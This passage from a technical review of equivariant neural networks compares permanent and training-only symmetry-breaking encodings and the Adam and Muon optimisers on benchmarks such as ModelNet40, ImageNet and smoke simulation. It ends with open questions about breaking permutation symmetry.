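| ImageNet, ordinary images: accuracy (%) | 70.6 | 71.1 | 71.4 |
| ImageNet, shifted images: accuracy (%) | 70.6 | 71.1 | 70.3 |
| Smoke, later times: error | 0.812 | 0.798 | 0.796 |
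| Smoke, new simulations: error | 0.598 | 0.582 | 0.585 |

Giving Rapidash the orientation as an input raised its accuracy on aligned shapes by about four points, but this network failed when the test rotated the shapes without changing the orientation input to match. Temporary asymmetry raised accuracy by only about one point, which is within the variation between runs, but it kept that accuracy on rotated shapes. Dense layers did about as well, with 84.3% on aligned shapes and 84.2% on rotated ones.

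On ImageNet, the encoding faded out over the first 320 of 400 epochs. The finished network kept 0.5 of the 0.8 points that a permanent encoding gained, and shifts didn't reduce its accuracy. This result comes from only two training runs per method.

The smoke task is only approximately symmetric, so a permanent encoding could exploit its asymmetry. Breaking symmetry only during training still did about equally well, so most of the improvement on this task seems to come from easier training rather than from fitting the asymmetry. However, the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

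### Other explanations for the gain

The VN-PointNet that scored 79.6% has the same equivariant architecture as the one that scored 67.5%, so extra capacity in the finished network can't explain the improvement. Chen and colleagues proved that equivariance can reduce what a network of a given size can represent, but here the strict network could represent a much better solution than the one it reached in training. Extra weights during training don't explain the improvement either, because the added encoding introduced only one new weight, γ, and beat dense layers that introduced seven million.

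The encoding might work partly as noise. Its sinusoidal version initially moves each point by at least 1, which is large because people usually scale these shapes to fit inside a sphere of radius 1. If the points come in arbitrary order, this resembles adding random noise to the shape, which can reduce overfitting. The recurrent modulation method, which reached 80% on a similar test, also adds noise of learned strength to its layers. However, VN-PointNet's training loss fell faster with the encoding and stayed lower for most of training. Noise that only prevented overfitting would normally raise the training loss, so this suggests that the encoding helps optimisation. Training with random noise of the same learned size would test this more directly.

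Poorly chosen training settings could also make the strict network look worse than it is. Michaeli and colleagues tried 20 combinations of encoding, schedule and penalty for each way of feeding the encoding to VN-PointNet, but they kept the strict network's original learning rate and weight decay. They also report the best validation accuracy from each run, which inflates the results for every method.

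On the charged-particle prediction task, the strict network was tuned first, and the gain was much smaller. The strict network's error was 0.0044, compared with 0.0043 for dense layers and 0.0042 for the encoding. The same architecture had an error of 0.0056 in the earlier comparison of adaptive methods, so training settings may matter more here than either form of relaxation. With the constrained-optimisation method's training procedure, an encoding at the input didn't help. An encoding at every layer reduced the error from 0.0041 to 0.0040, and that method's unconstrained branches reduced it to 0.0038.

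Changing the optimiser can help too. Stupariu and Manolache (2026) compared Adam with Muon in *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks*. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay for both and did not break any symmetry. Adam is a standard optimiser that sets a separate step size for each weight, while Muon makes each update act more evenly across the directions of a weight matrix. The table gives accuracy on ModelNet40. These versions of PointNet and DGCNN respect permutation symmetry but not rotation symmetry, while EGNN respects both.

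| Network | Adam (%) | Muon (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EGNN | 76.9 | 82.1 |
| PointNet | 84.5 | 87.2 |
| DGCNN | 87.1 | 89.1 |

Muon improved all three, and EGNN the most. But on a permutation-equivariant message-passing network for molecules, Muon on average matched Adam on one dataset and did worse on another. The study had no unconstrained network for comparison, so the symmetry may not have caused the difficulty that Muon eased. Still, the results show that a strictly equivariant network trained with Adam can be a weak baseline. No one has tested whether an encoding would still help VN-PointNet when it is trained with Muon.

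### What remains open for permutations

Michaeli and colleagues say that applying their method to permutations is an open question. But their sinusoidal encoding breaks permutation symmetry as well as rotation symmetry, because it gives each point a different code.

One of their additional tests partly separates the two symmetries. A single learned vector, shared by all the points, preserves permutation symmetry but breaks symmetry under every rotation except those about its own axis. With this vector, VN-PointNet reached 69.4%. With three shared vectors, which break all rotational symmetry, it reached 70.5%. With the sinusoidal encoding, fed in the same way, it reached 79.3%. Most of the gain therefore appeared only with codes that differ between points.

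This doesn't prove that breaking permutation symmetry caused the gain. The codes also differ in size and in how much they resemble noise, and Michaeli and colleagues did not retune the version with three vectors. For VN-DGCNN, all these encodings gave almost the same accuracy.

A cleaner experiment would multiply the coordinates of point k by 1 + λγs_k, where s_k is a fixed number for each position in the list. Rotating the shape before or after this multiplication gives the same result, so the change would break only permutation symmetry. Reshuffling the points at every pass would show whether the network benefits from a stable order or just from noise. It would also keep the network from relying on a conventional order it has to give up later, as probably happened with the standard poses.

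The closest evidence for permutations comes from the graph generator of Honoré and colleagues, but it still used its node codes after training, so it doesn't show whether an exactly permutation-equivariant network would retain the benefit.
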